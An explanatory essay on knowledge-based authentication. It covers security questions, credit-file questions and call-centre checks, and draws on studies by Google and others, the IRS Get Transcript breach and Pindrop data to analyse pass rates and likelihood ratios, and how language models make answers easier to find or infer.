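# Knowledge-Based Authentication, Essays and Interviews After Language Models

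## What a question can prove about the person answering

Knowledge-based authentication (KBA) checks a person's identity by asking for facts that only that person should know. Banks ask for a mother's maiden name, email providers for the name of a first pet, and some US government websites for details from the applicant's credit file. Colleges and employers do something similar, but looser, when they read a personal essay or hold an interview and judge from the answers whether the applicant really had the experience or has the skill. All of these checks rest on the assumption that the wrong person will find it hard to answer well. Language models weaken that assumption because anyone can use one to find, infer or invent an answer with almost no effort.

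### Early history

The Emigrant Savings Bank opened in New York in 1850 with a mostly Irish clientele, many of whom had left Ireland during the Famine. Its clerks entered each new depositor's personal details in volumes the bank called Test Books. According to the New York Genealogical and Biographical Society's *Using the Records of the Emigrant Savings Bank*, they asked for the depositor's address and birthplace, ship and date of arrival, parents' names and the whereabouts of any brothers and sisters. An entry from October 1856 records that Michael Sullivan, a Long Island farmer, had reached New York on the *Rodiana* five years earlier and had two brothers, Cornelius and David, and a sister, Ellen, still in Ireland. A depositor who lost his passbook could get a new one by giving the clerk the details in the Test Book. Salvato (1997), in *A User's Guide to the Emigrant Savings Bank Records*,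 calls this a "practical identity test" and notes that it was used especially for depositors who could not read or write and so had no useful signature to compare.

The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in *Frank Miller* (2011), traces the use of the mother's maiden name as a secret back to at least 1882, when a telegraph codebook by Miller, a Sacramento banker, included a codeword for the purpose. Bellovin notes that the codebook had no codewords for most family names, so the maiden name itself would almost certainly have been sent in plain text, where any eavesdropper could pick it out. A customer whose secret leaks this way cannot replace it, because a mother's maiden name does not change.

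In 1906 William Hayden, a Baltimore banker, described his own bank's version to a meeting of American bankers. The signature card had spaces for birthplace, residence, occupation, age and mother's maiden name. Hayden considered the maiden name a "strong test of identity" because people outside the family rarely knew it. The question therefore protected customers from strangers, who by his account rarely tried to withdraw money from a customer's account, but gave little protection from relatives. Sullivan's brother Cornelius could have answered nearly everything in the Test Book. Websites adopted security questions in the 2000s, largely so that people could reset their own passwords without calling a help desk. Strangers then became the main threat, because anyone with an internet connection could try an account.

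### Four claims

An organisation that questions someone may want to establish that they are the named person (identity), that they are human (humanity), that the experience, text or skill is their own (ownership), or that they have not already applied under another name (uniqueness). A person can meet any one of these conditions while failing another.

Identity proofing establishes, usually at first contact, that an applicant is the real person he or she claims to be. Authentication checks that a returning user is the same person who opened the account. In *Data Protection* (2019), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, divides proofing into working out which person the applicant claims to be and checking whether that claim is true. If a John Smith applies for a benefit online, his name, address, birth date and Social Security number tell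 the agency which of thousands of John Smiths he claims to be. The agency needs further evidence that he is that person. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the technical standards for federal agencies, makes the same distinction. In NIST's *Glossary*, "knowledge-based verification", its term for KBA used in proofing, excludes personal details that an organisation collects only to work out which person the applicant means. A correct Social Security number is thus part of the applicant's claim and does not prove it.

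KBA has two forms. In static KBA, the person chooses the questions and answers in advance, such as the name of a first pet. It works only for authentication, because a first-time visitor has nothing on file. In dynamic KBA, the organisation generates the questions on the spot from records such as a credit file, so it can question people it has never met. Static KBA can show that someone is the person who opened the account, but not that the person gave their real identity. The clerk who opened Sullivan's account in 1856 had no easy way to check his story. A man who gave a false name and a false ship would have passed every later check against the bank's Test Book, provided he remembered his answers.

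Being human is a much weaker claim. NIST defines a natural person as "a real-life human being, not synthetic or artificial", and a website that asks visitors to read distorted letters checks only for that. Any human passes, including one who is lying about everything else. Personhood credentials are digital credentials with the same limit by design. They prove that the holder is a real person without revealing which one.

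Ownership of an answer matters most to colleges and employers. An admissions officer usually trusts the name on an essay, but wonders whether the applicant wrote it and lived through the hardship it describes. A student with a valid passport can fail on both points. A job candidate can likewise be who he says he is and still read his answers off a second screen.

Uniqueness is the claim that people most easily overlook, because organisations seldom state it. It matters differently for two kinds of false identity. A stolen identity belongs to a real person other than the applicant, while a synthetic identity is an invented person, often assembled from real and made-up details. The typical synthetic identity that the Federal Reserve (2019) describes combines a legitimate Social Security number with a fictitious name, address or date of birth. The Federal Reserve's later *Synthetic Identity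 Fraud Defined* lists "credit repair" among the uses of synthetic identities, meaning that a person with bad debts applies for credit as somebody new. That applicant is human and may well have written every word on the form. He can answer questions about the invented person's history because he made it up, but he gives the lender the false impression that it has never dealt with him before.

The Federal Reserve's list also includes people who use a synthetic identity to get a job, a flat or a bank account and intend to pay their bills, so checking payment records does not expose them either. No question put to a single applicant can establish uniqueness, so the organisation has to compare applicants with one another.

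### Recorded answers and plausible answers

Organisations can check some answers against a record, but can only judge whether others are plausible. A bank compares a customer's answer about their mother's maiden name with the name on file, so an impostor has to find, infer or guess that particular name. Someone reading an applicant's essay about caring for a sick grandfather has no such record. The reader can do little more than ask whether the story is consistent and sounds like a seventeen-year-old wrote it, so an invented story can pass.

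The security researcher Joseph Bonneau describes several of these routes in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evaluating statistical attacks on personal knowledge questions* (2010). Many answers sit in public records or elsewhere online, and friends and acquaintances know or can work out many of the rest. Answers can also be inferred, since a man who posts about his school reunion has more or less revealed which town he grew up in. Bonneau himself studied pure guessing by a "trawling attacker" who knows nothing about any particular customer, tries common surnames such as Smith, Jones and Johnson, and moves on to the next account when they fail. Because some names are very common, this works on a small share of a large number of accounts. He calculated that three guesses per account would succeed on at least about one in 84, unless the question asks for a full name. The attacker needs many accounts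 to try but doesn't need to sound convincing, because the computer only matches strings.

Organisations can move a question from one category to the other. An employer can turn a plausible answer into a recorded one by calling the candidate's previous manager, and a college can do so by asking for an official transcript. Returning to a point twenty minutes later in an interview is a weaker check because it only compares the candidate's answers with each other, so it catches only liars who contradict themselves. Customers sometimes change a question themselves by deliberately giving the bank a false maiden name that nobody can look up. This improves security because the answer exists only in the bank's record, but the customer may forget it.

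### The likelihood ratio

Two numbers describe how well any of these checks separates the right people from the wrong ones. The genuine pass rate is the share of honest people who pass. The impostor pass rate is the share of impostors, human or automated, who pass the same check. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = genuine pass rate ÷ impostor pass rate

Forensic scientists use the same ratio to express how strongly an examiner's decision supports two spent cartridge cases having come from one gun. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* explains that the ratio runs from zero to infinity. At 1, the decision supports the same gun and different guns equally, so passing an identity check with a ratio of 1 gives the organisation no evidence about who the person is. Below 1, passing is evidence against the person, which can happen if impostors with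 good tools come to pass more often than nervous or forgetful honest people.

The ratio does not say how likely it is that a given person is genuine, because that also depends on who is applying. The full rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the number of genuine applicants per impostor before the check, and the posterior odds are the same number among those who pass. If *G* genuine applicants and *I* impostors take the check, the number who pass from each group is its size times its pass rate. The posterior odds are therefore the prior odds, *G*/*I*, multiplied by the ratio of the genuine pass rate to the impostor pass rate.

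In an invented example, a check passes 90% of genuine people and 5% of impostors, so its likelihood ratio is 18. Impostors then get better tools and pass 85% of the time, which lowers the ratio to about 1.06. The table applies both versions to 1,000 applicants.

| Invented mix of 1,000 applicants | Impostor pass rate | Genuine people who pass | Impostors who pass | Impostors as a share of those who pass |
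|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 genuine, 100 impostors | 5% | 810 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 900 genuine, 100 impostors | 85% | 810 | 85 | 9.5% |
| 100 genuine, 900 impostors | 5% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 100 genuine, 900 impostors | 85% | 90 | 765 | 89% |

With the first mix, impostors make up 10% of applicants and still make up 9.5% of those who pass the weakened check. The check rejects 90 genuine applicants, as many as before, but now only 15 impostors, so six of every seven people it rejects are genuine.

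In the third row, a good check gives a poor result because the prior odds were bad. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives a more extreme example. If any of 100,000 guns could have fired a bullet, a comparison with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 still leaves odds of only about 1 to 10 that the matching gun fired it. Forensic experts generally report only the ratio because, as *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* explains, the prior odds depend on information outside the expert's evidence. Similarly, a company that sells identity checks can measure pass rates but does not know how many fraudsters apply to a particular bank.

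The ratio depends on the kind of impostor but not on the number of impostors. A question about a mother's maiden name may have a ratio in the hundreds against strangers and close to 1 against a sister. Anyone who quotes a ratio for a check therefore needs to say which impostors were tested.

Asking more questions can make the test worse if an impostor who can answer one question can answer them all. A reader of Bonneau's post had suggested using several questions. If the example's pass rates of 90% for genuine people and 5% for impostors held independently for each of four questions, the ratio between them would rise from 18 to more than 100,000. Bonneau replied that research and trickery are not much harder for several questions than for one, while honest people become more and more likely to forget something. If the 5% of impostors who pass have a stolen file that answers everything, they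 still pass all four questions, but only about 66% of genuine people do, and the ratio falls from 18 to 13.

### What language models change

The first change is that false accounts take less time to write. Inventing a difficult childhood used to take an evening, and a second account took another. A language model can draft each in seconds for very little money. It also writes fluently in most widely used languages, so readers can no longer rely on clumsy phrasing as a warning sign. Honest applicants writing in their second language get the same help, though, so the genuine pass rate may rise too. The likelihood ratio falls only if the impostors' pass rate rises proportionally more, which is likely where impostors were the ones failing.

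The third change is consistency. Invented biographies used to fail as the details added up, because inventors had to remember the ship, the port, the date and the sister's name without contradicting themselves. A model given its earlier answers can keep a long story consistent across a form, an essay and a series of follow-up emails. The fourth change is speed. Services that run dynamic KBA usually limit the time for each answer so that an impostor cannot look it up, but the limit gives less protection as looking things up gets faster.

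Fluency and consistency help most when an organisation can judge only whether an answer is plausible. They don't help when it can check the answer against a record, such as one that gives the name of Sullivan's brother as Cornelius. For those answers, language models matter because they can find and infer facts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and only pseudonymous profiles and conversations. The agent identified users of Hacker News, a technology forum, with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours. The team also built a procedure for matching people across two large collections of text. A model extracts identifying details, searches for candidates whose text is similar in meaning, and then reasons over the best candidates to discard false matches. Earlier work of this kind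 needed structured data such as film ratings, but this procedure works on ordinary prose.

That is good evidence that scattered remarks can now be pieced together. It bears on KBA only indirectly, because the agent started with text and looked for a name, while an impostor facing a security question starts with the name and needs a fact. In one test, the agent identified only 9 of 125 scientists from anonymised interviews, according to the team's online summary of *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. An investigator looking for one particular scientist would probably have failed, but somebody working through a long list, as Bonneau's trawling attacker does, would consider 7% a good success rate. The team expects performance to improve as costs fall.

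Making false applications easier to produce also changes the prior odds, even if the pass rates stay the same. Few people will send a hundred false applications if each takes an evening's work, but a handful of people can send thousands if each takes almost none. An organisation can then move from the first row of the table to the third, where a third of the people who pass are impostors, even though its check works as well as before and the likelihood ratio is still 18.

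## Security questions whose answers are set in advance

The ratio of 18 is invented, but Google's researchers have measured real pass rates for static KBA. Their measurements serve as a baseline because they date from the 2010s, before the public had capable language models. To interpret them, it helps to know what a website does with an answer after the customer gives it and before somebody tries to use it.

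### From enrolment to lockout

At enrolment the customer picks a question from a list, or writes one, and types an answer. *What's in a Name?*, a 2010 paper by Bonneau, Just and Matthews, cites a collection of about 500 customer-written questions, of which 34% asked for a person's name, 20% for a place and 15% for a pet's name. About 70% of the answers are therefore proper names, and an attacker can learn which names are common from government statistics, lists of schools and local pet registers.

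A careful website then stores only a hash of the answer, the output of a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse, so that it can check later answers without keeping a readable copy. Hashing protects a good password because a thief who steals the database would have to try an enormous number of candidates. It does little to protect a maiden name, since the thief can quickly hash every common surname and look for matches. Some websites store the answers unhashed. *Analyzing 4 Million Real-World Personal Knowledge Questions* (Golla and Dürmuth, 2015) examines 3.9 million answers that leaked in plain text from an online dating site. Anyone with such a list can try the answers on other websites that ask the same people the same questions.

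A site asks its security questions when somebody claims to own an account, usually by entering a username and reporting a forgotten password. Google has also asked security questions of people who entered the right password but whose sign-in looked suspicious, for instance because it came from a new country.

Software then compares the new answer with the stored one. The simplest software requires an exact match, so it rejects honest people who remember the fact but type it differently. For example, people may type a US phone number with or without hyphens or the area code. Chan and Chan (2026) tested a more lenient method that uses a language model in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*. They prepared 1,000 questions with reference answers, along with reworded correct answers and wrong answers, and had Llama-3.3-70B decide which to accept. They combined its decision with a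 score for how close the two answers were in meaning. The system accepted 99.5% of the reworded correct answers and 0.1% of the wrong ones.

This is a fair test of tolerance for wording, but it included no one who had forgotten an answer or was trying to break in. One sample question asks for a mother's maiden name, and the stored answer is "Ng", a common surname in Hong Kong, where many of the samples are set. An impostor who guessed "Ng" would pass under either kind of comparison.

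Finally, the website counts failed attempts and locks the account after a few, because otherwise an attacker would eventually guess the right surname. United Airlines told Krebs on Security (2016), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, that it shuffled its questions to confuse automated programs and stopped asking any question that someone had answered wrongly. Repeated failures could lock the account until the customer phoned. Krebs found his own account locked and didn't know why. When he phoned, an agent unlocked it in under two minutes after asking only for his name and frequent flyer number. An impostor with those two details could presumably have got the account unlocked too.

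### Measuring how easy an answer is to guess

Because websites limit the number of attempts, the natural measure is the share of accounts that an attacker can enter within the limit. The best plan for Bonneau's trawling attacker, who knows nothing about the account holder, is to try answers in order of how common they are. If p₁ is the share of users who gave the most common answer, p₂ the share who gave the next, and so on, the chance of success within *n* guesses is

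λₙ = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This is a ceiling. However clever the guesser, nobody can beat λₙ without knowing something about the particular person.

To compare a question with a randomly chosen secret, Bonneau, Just and Matthews convert λₙ into bits. If a secret is equally likely to be any of *N* possibilities, it is worth log₂ *N* bits, and *n* guesses find it with probability *n*/*N*. Setting *n*/*N* equal to λₙ gives

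effective bits = log₂(*n* ÷ λₙ)

In their example, a third of people share one answer, and each of the next most common answers is given by one person in eighteen. Four guesses succeed half the time (1/3 + 3/18), the same as against eight equally likely answers, so the question is worth 3 bits.

A thief with a stolen database of hashes faces no lockout, so the calculation for that case starts instead from the share of accounts the thief wants to break. It then works out how many guesses per account this takes and converts the result to bits with the same formula. If the example has thirteen possible answers, breaking the easiest third of accounts takes one guess each, or 1.6 bits. Breaking half takes 3 bits, and breaking all of them takes 3.7. The question is therefore much weaker against an attacker who doesn't care which accounts they break than against one who must break every account.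 The Google study described next used a refined version, which also allows for the attacker moving on from each account as soon as a guess succeeds.

### What Google found

*Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) applied these measures to real answers from Google's users. According to conference slides by Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues, the data included hundreds of millions of answers, with more than 100,000 in every group analysed, and about 11 million account recovery attempts in 2013. The 2010 paper had relied on outside statistics such as surname counts, and the real answers were easier to guess than those statistics implied.

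A single guess, "pizza", matched the favourite food of 19.7% of English-speaking users, according to Bursztein and Caron (2015) in *New Research*, a post on Google's security blog. By the formula above, that is 2.3 bits, about as hard to guess as a food picked at random from a list of five. Ten guesses found the city of birth of 39% of Korean speakers and the father's middle name of 21% of Spanish speakers. Questions that should have a different answer for each person also did poorly. A 2016 blog summary of *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* reports that one guess would match the frequent flyer answer of 4.2% of English speakers, because many users had entered something other than their real number, and often the same thing.

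The study's best-known figure on false answers is 37%, and sources disagree about what it measures. In the paper's abstract, it is the share of people admitting to fake answers who said they gave them to make guessing harder. Google's blog post gives it as a share of people in general, and PLANADVISER's *Secret Questions Can Be Easy to Break*, a trade-press article, as a share of 1,500 survey respondents. The abstract's version is the most careful, and it does not show how many users lie. People disguised their answers in predictable ways, which on the whole made the answers easier to guess. Golla and Dürmuth also found untruthful answers in the dating site's list.

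An attacker can learn which answers are common without Google's data. The researchers paid $100 in total to have 1,000 people on a crowdsourcing site name their favourite food and their father's middle name. The job took less than a day, and the resulting list closely approximated the real distribution of answers.

Some 40% of English-speaking users in the US could not recall their answer when they needed it, whereas over 80% could enter a reset code that Google had sent by text message, and nearly 75% could enter one sent by email. PLANADVISER reports that 74% of people could still give their favourite food after a month, 53% after three months and 47% after a year. A correct answer after a year is therefore roughly 2.4 times as likely to come from the account's owner as from a stranger with one guess, who would be right 19.7% of the time with "pizza". The questions that were hardest to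 guess were also the hardest to remember, with recall of 22% for a library card number and 9% for a frequent flyer number. Bonneau and colleagues concluded that it was next to impossible to find a question that was both secure and memorable, and that websites should use the questions only alongside other evidence.

### Asking two questions

The obvious fix is to ask more than one question. Google never did this, but Bursztein and Caron calculated what would happen if it asked the two questions its users remembered best. The pass rates below are theirs, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

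| Question | Genuine users who recall the answer | Impostors who guess it in ten tries | Likelihood ratio | Genuine users rejected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 79% | 6.9% | 11 | 210 |
| Father's middle name | 74% | 14.6% | 5 | 260 |
| Both | 59% | 1% | 59 | 410 |

The bottom row is the product of the two rows above it, which assumes that the answers are unrelated. This slightly overstates the security against guessing. A man born in Seoul is unlikely to have a father whose middle name is José, so an attacker who guesses the city correctly has a better chance of guessing the name.

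Asking both questions instead of the birth city alone raises the ratio about fivefold but turns away 200 more of every 1,000 genuine users. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many impostors try to get in. If 100 impostors try alongside 1,000 genuine users, the second question stops about six more impostors but also turns away 200 more genuine users.

### Impostors who know something

These ratios all apply to a stranger guessing from a list of common answers. In 2008 somebody broke into the Yahoo email account of Sarah Palin, then governor of Alaska and the Republican candidate for vice-president. According to the slides by Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues, the intruder had to give her date of birth and say where she had met her husband. The Register's *Password reset questions dead easy to guess* (2010) reported that publicly available information was enough to answer both questions.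 The second question added almost no protection, because a search that answers one question about a famous person tends to answer the next.

Even when someone is not famous, friends may know the answers to their security questions, and public records may contain them. Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009), in *It's no secret*, had participants answer the questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were using, then invited their acquaintances to guess the answers. The 2010 paper describes the acquaintances' success rate as high. It also cites research showing that birth and marriage records reveal the mother's maiden name of at least 30% of Texans.

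*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence on real hijackers. It examined 2018 sign-ins to Google accounts by phishers, who steal passwords by luring victims to fake sign-in pages. When asked a security question, phishers failed to get past it 93% of the time (plus or minus four points). Many skipped it, and 78% of the answers they gave were wrong. Genuine users signing in from an unfamiliar device passed only 48% of the time, counting those who skipped the question or gave up. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 7, but could be anywhere from 4 to 16 given the margin of error. Among people recovering an account after forgetting a password, the genuine pass rate was 22%, which would put the ratio near 3.

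Google sometimes asked instead for the user's registered phone number. Genuine users on an unfamiliar device passed 65% of the time and phishers 74%, so a correct answer was slight evidence that the person was a phisher (likelihood ratio 0.88). To explain both results, Doerfler and colleagues suggest that people know their own phone number and will type it into a fake page that asks for it, but have forgotten their security answers and so cannot give them away.

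### What a language model adds

Before language models, attackers had to choose between researching one valuable person in depth and trying something crude on millions. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that models remove this choice, because software can now research each ordinary victim as closely as attackers once researched only prominent people, such as a governor. This applies well to security questions, which protected most people mainly because nobody would spend an evening researching them. How much a model helps depends on how the impostor gets the answer.

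A language model adds little to pure guessing. A list of common surnames was already free, a list of favourite foods cost $100, and λₙ limits how often anyone can succeed with such lists. A model can exceed that limit only by using what it knows about the target. If it can tell that an account belongs to a Korean speaker, it can switch to the list of Korean birthplaces, where ten guesses succeed 39% of the time. Carlini and colleagues suggest going further by training a model to predict the most likely secrets of a person with a given name, age and set of hobbies.

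They did not try it, and *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) gives some reason for caution. It reports that language models struggle to guess passwords from details such as a user's full name, birthdate, hobbies and email address, and that models trained specially on leaked passwords do better than general ones. This result only partly applies to security questions, because people make up their passwords, often to be odd, while a birthplace is a fact that fits with the rest of a person's life. A model that is bad at guessing passwords may be good at guessing birthplaces, and the general models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than those of 2025.

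Language models have made the most difference to inference from public writing. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that a model could infer personal attributes from people's online writing. Someone who never names her home town may still complain about its one bridge or mention the local paper. Before language models, an attacker could find such clues only by reading years of posts. In experiments by Lermen and colleagues, an agent linked pseudonymous Hacker News accounts to real names. Once a model has tied a pseudonym to a customer, an attacker can use everything written under it to answer questions about her, including anything she thought was safe to say under that name about her first dog.

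Looking facts up has also become cheaper, at least for an impostor who already has a large set of documents. Carlini and colleagues ran models over half a million emails of 150 employees of Enron, the US energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse. Conventional software for spotting leaked data found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. The model cost between $60 and $100, or 40 to 67 cents a person, against $1.50 in total for the conventional software. The team expects the price to keep falling, noting that GPT-4o mini was already more precise than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price. The models could also report things that no search for a pattern would find, such as an executive's affair with a colleague, so they could probably also find answers to security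 questions, such as where someone grew up. But an impostor who can read a person's email can often reset their passwords without answering any questions, so this matters most to banks and other organisations that ask questions on top of an email code.

The last route is to get the answer from the victim. The phishers of 2018 sent people to a page that asked for their answers, but failed because people had forgotten them. A conversation may work better, because a friendly stranger who asks where you went to school wants the fact itself, which people remember better than what they typed into a form six years ago. A model can hold thousands of such conversations at once. Carlini and colleagues cite research suggesting that models already write phishing emails about as well as human experts, which makes it plausible that models could also get answers this way. However, getting someone to click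 is easier than drawing out a biography, and the experiments they cite measured only phishing for clicks.

Of the recent studies, only Chan and Chan's tested a part of KBA itself, the defender's software. Carlini and colleagues list guessing security questions among the attacks they could not easily test in a realistic and ethical way. The email and deanonymisation experiments show that a model can carry out parts of such an attack, finding facts in a pile of documents and linking a pseudonym to a name. In the password study, models did badly at another part, guessing a secret from personal details. None of these experiments measured how often a model would get through a bank's questions.

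Google's own figures show that a second question can stop adding evidence even if an impostor rarely finds the answers. Suppose a model finds both the birth city and the father's middle name of some targets, and tries ten common guesses for the rest. Once it finds both for about 14% of targets, the likelihood ratio for the pair of questions drops below the ratio for the birth city alone. Both ratios are then close to 4, and the second question still turns away another 200 genuine users in every 1,000. The Texas records revealed maiden names for at least twice that 14% share of people, without any model.

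### Random answers

Websites can make guessing harder by refusing common answers at enrolment, as the 2010 paper proposed. With "pizza" and other favourites banned, an attacker's first few guesses would succeed against far fewer people. The rule doesn't stop an attacker from using a model to find answers in the customer's posts, and it pushes customers toward answers they will forget.

Customers can protect themselves better by giving a random answer. A customer asked for a first pet's name can have a password manager, a program that generates and stores secrets, produce sixteen random lower-case letters and save them next to the password. That answer has a strength of about 75 bits, against 2.3 for a favourite food. It is not on any list of common answers or in any online post, and an attacker who learns the pet's real name cannot use it to answer the question. People in Google's data who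 made up false answers chose predictable ones and then forgot them. A password manager avoids both problems because it picks the letters at random and stores them.

A made-up answer that is different for each site and kept in a password manager is in effect a second password. The customer can still paste it into a fake sign-in page, and the website can still leak it, although a leak from one site no longer opens accounts on others. It is also poorly suited to account recovery, the question's purpose, because a customer who loses the password manager loses both the password and the answer. Some websites don't allow made-up answers and offer only a fixed menu.

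Telephone support is another weak point. An agent who sees gibberish on the screen may be satisfied when the caller says "I just typed some random letters". A few unrelated words, such as "marmalade trombone gravel", are easier for the real customer to read out and much harder for an impostor to bluff past.

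## Questions drawn from credit files, public records and recent activity

A random answer to a security question protects only a customer who has already opened an account and stored the answer. For first-time applicants, agencies and lenders use dynamic KBA and get the questions from companies that hold records on the applicants. In the US the usual suppliers are the three nationwide credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which keep records of how people borrow and repay.

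### From credit file to pass score

GAO described the process in its 2019 audit of six federal agencies. Credit bureaus build their files from banks, utilities, mobile phone companies, public records and government sources. An applicant enters a name, address, date of birth and Social Security number, which the bureau uses to find the matching file. The bureau's software turns entries in that file into multiple-choice questions, typically about lenders, mortgage details, credit card accounts or past addresses, and sends them to the agency's website. The website sends back the applicant's answers, and the software checks them against the file and returns a result. The agency never sees the file, so it cannot tell whether an honest applicant failed because the file was wrong.

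The agency chooses how many questions to ask and how many the applicant must get right. The table shows the effect of that choice in a hypothetical check with four questions and five options for each. Someone who guesses at random has a 2.7% chance of getting at least three right (4 × (1/5)³ × (4/5) + (1/5)⁴).

| Applicant | Passes if three of four are enough | Passes if all four are needed |
|---|---|---|
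| Knows nothing and guesses | 2.7% | 0.16% |
| Knows one answer, guesses the rest | 10% | 0.8% |
| Knows two answers, guesses the rest | 36% | 4% |
| Knows all four answers | 100% | 100% |
| Honest, gets each question right 85% of the time | 89% | 52% |

The stricter score raises the likelihood ratio from about 33 to more than 300 against a blind guesser. It lowers the ratio from 0.89 to 0.52 against an impostor who has the whole file, because it turns away only honest people. An agency that raises the pass score in response to reports of fraud may therefore make the check worse.

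In 2019 several federal services relied on these questions. Healthcare.gov used them for people applying for health insurance, and those who failed went through a manual review by mail. The Social Security Administration used them for its online accounts and let people verify their identity in person instead. The Postal Service used them for Informed Delivery, which had over 13 million users and shows them images of their incoming letters. An impostor who passed could see what mail a victim was about to get, presumably including letters from banks.

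### The tax transcript breach

In January 2014 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened Get Transcript, a web service that let taxpayers download old returns and records of their income. It supplied 23 million transcripts between October 2014 and mid-April 2015. Users had to confirm an email address, enter five personal details and then answer questions administered by a credit bureau. The IRS called these "out-of-wallet" questions, meaning that a thief would not find the answers in a stolen wallet. The questions are blacked out in the published audits, but John Koskinen, then the IRS commissioner, gave the size of a monthly home or car payment as an example, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

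Bounced emails, rather than the questions, alerted the IRS to the thieves. *The Internal Revenue Service Did Not Identify and Assist All Individuals* (2016), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports that IRS security staff noticed on 14 May 2015 that a large number of confirmation emails had bounced. They traced the emails to suspicious internet domains, several of which one person had registered under the same foreign name and address. The IRS took the service down a week later.

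The first count covered 224,688 attempts to get into taxpayers' records. In 151,943 of them (68%), the thieves entered all five personal details correctly and went on to the questions, which they passed 124,870 times (82%). The form that asked for basic details thus stopped about a third of the attempts, while the questions, which only the taxpayer should have been able to answer, stopped 18% of those that reached them. Some of the failures were system errors, so the check may have been slightly less effective than these figures suggest.

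A later audit, TIGTA's *Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen Electronic Authentication Process Controls* (2016), cites an IRS estimate that about 22% of legitimate taxpayers could not get through. The likelihood ratio for the whole process is therefore 78% divided by 56%, or about 1.4. The IRS did not break down the 22% by step, but the two extreme cases set limits on the ratio for the questions alone. If legitimate taxpayers never failed the earlier step of entering their own details, they passed the questions 78% of the time and the ratio was 0.95. If they failed only at that earlier step, they always passed the questions and the ratio was 1.2. In either case, the IRS could infer almost nothing from correct answers about whether the person was the real taxpayer.

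Further investigation had raised the IRS's count of accounts that thieves might have reached to 724,000 by September 2016. The agency warned that some of these cases would prove legitimate, since relatives or tax preparers sometimes use one email address for several people. It had identified about 252,400 potentially fraudulent tax returns connected with the breach. It stopped roughly 189,400 of them, which claimed $1.55 billion in refunds, but had already paid $490 million on the other 63,000, or nearly $7,800 each.

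TIGTA found failures unrelated to the questions. In July 2014, one user tried to authenticate 902 times within 24 hours, far above the level that should have triggered an alert, while IRS staff were not monitoring the logs adequately. The IRS had also rated the service as low risk, so it required no proof of identity beyond knowledge. Better monitoring would have reduced thefts, but it would not have made the questions better at distinguishing thieves from taxpayers.

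The thieves already had the answers from personal information stolen elsewhere. J. Russell George, the inspector general, told Congress that data breaches, the amount of information freely available online and the growth of e-commerce had made KBA less secure. The breach exposed more personal information. Some transcripts contained the Social Security numbers of the taxpayer's children, former spouse or day care provider, and most types contained financial details that other organisations might ask about.

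### A call centre where passing counted against the caller

Agents at banks and insurers ask similar questions over the phone, often after an automated menu has asked for the caller's account number. Pindrop (2022), a company that sells voice authentication to call centres, said in a press release for its annual report that fraudsters at one national call centre passed KBA 92% of the time, while genuine customers passed 46% of the time.

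Genuine customers passed 46% of the time and fraudsters 92%, a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so a pass halved the odds that the caller was genuine. Genuine customers failed 54% of the time and fraudsters 8%, so a failure multiplied the odds by 6.75.

Fraudulent calls are rare, so the effect is easy to miss. Across Pindrop's clients in 2021, one call in 1,199 was fraudulent, according to Biometric Update's *KBA twice as helpful to bad actors as customers*. The table applies that rate to the 92% and 46% figures, although the call centre they come from may have had more or less fraud than average.

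| Callers | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 119,800 genuine | 55,108 | 64,692 |
| 100 fraudulent | 92 | 8 |
| Fraudulent share | 1 in 600 | 1 in about 8,100 |

A call centre that gave extra scrutiny to callers who failed would question nearly 65,000 people to find eight fraudsters. Reversing the rule and trusting callers who failed would not help either, because fraudsters would quickly learn to get an answer wrong.

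Honest customers do worse because they answer from memory, whereas a fraudster can read the answers from a file. Ben Cunningham, Pindrop's director of product marketing, told the trade publication No Jitter that the gap existed mainly because criminals efficiently sell the answers, along with bank logins, on the dark web. The invented check above gives almost the same ratio, 0.52, when impostors know every answer and the agency demands a perfect score.

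The figures have several weaknesses. Pindrop sells the replacement for the method it was criticising. Its release doesn't give the number of calls or questions, or separate questions that customers had chosen from those drawn from records. The release says the KBA statistics came from two national call centres over three months, while Security Magazine describes three case studies, in all of which fraudsters passed more than 25% of the time. Biometric Update gives the genuine pass rate as 42%, which looks like a mistake, since the same Pindrop report gives 42% as the share of customers satisfied with identification by phone. The 92% is probably biased too, because fraudsters who fail the questions and hang up may never be noticed, so those whom investigators can count are disproportionately the ones who got through.

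Later data suggest that the 92% was near the top of the range. Pindrop's *2023 Voice Intelligence and Security Report* gives 40% to 80%. Its *2025 Voice Intelligence and Security Report* covers 2,490 fraud calls at ten financial institutions, where fraudsters passed 53% of the time on average. The rate was 9% at two institutions and 90% at another. A simple average of the ten rates is 46%, so the 53% presumably gives more weight to institutions with more fraud calls.

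The spread in fraudsters' pass rates matters more than the average. If genuine customers passed 46% of the time everywhere, which Pindrop does not claim, the likelihood ratio would be about 5 where fraudsters passed 9% of the time and 0.5 where they passed 90%. Pindrop attributes the differences to the business and the data available to the fraudster. To know whether its own questions work, an institution therefore has to measure them, because the national figures could overstate or understate their performance.

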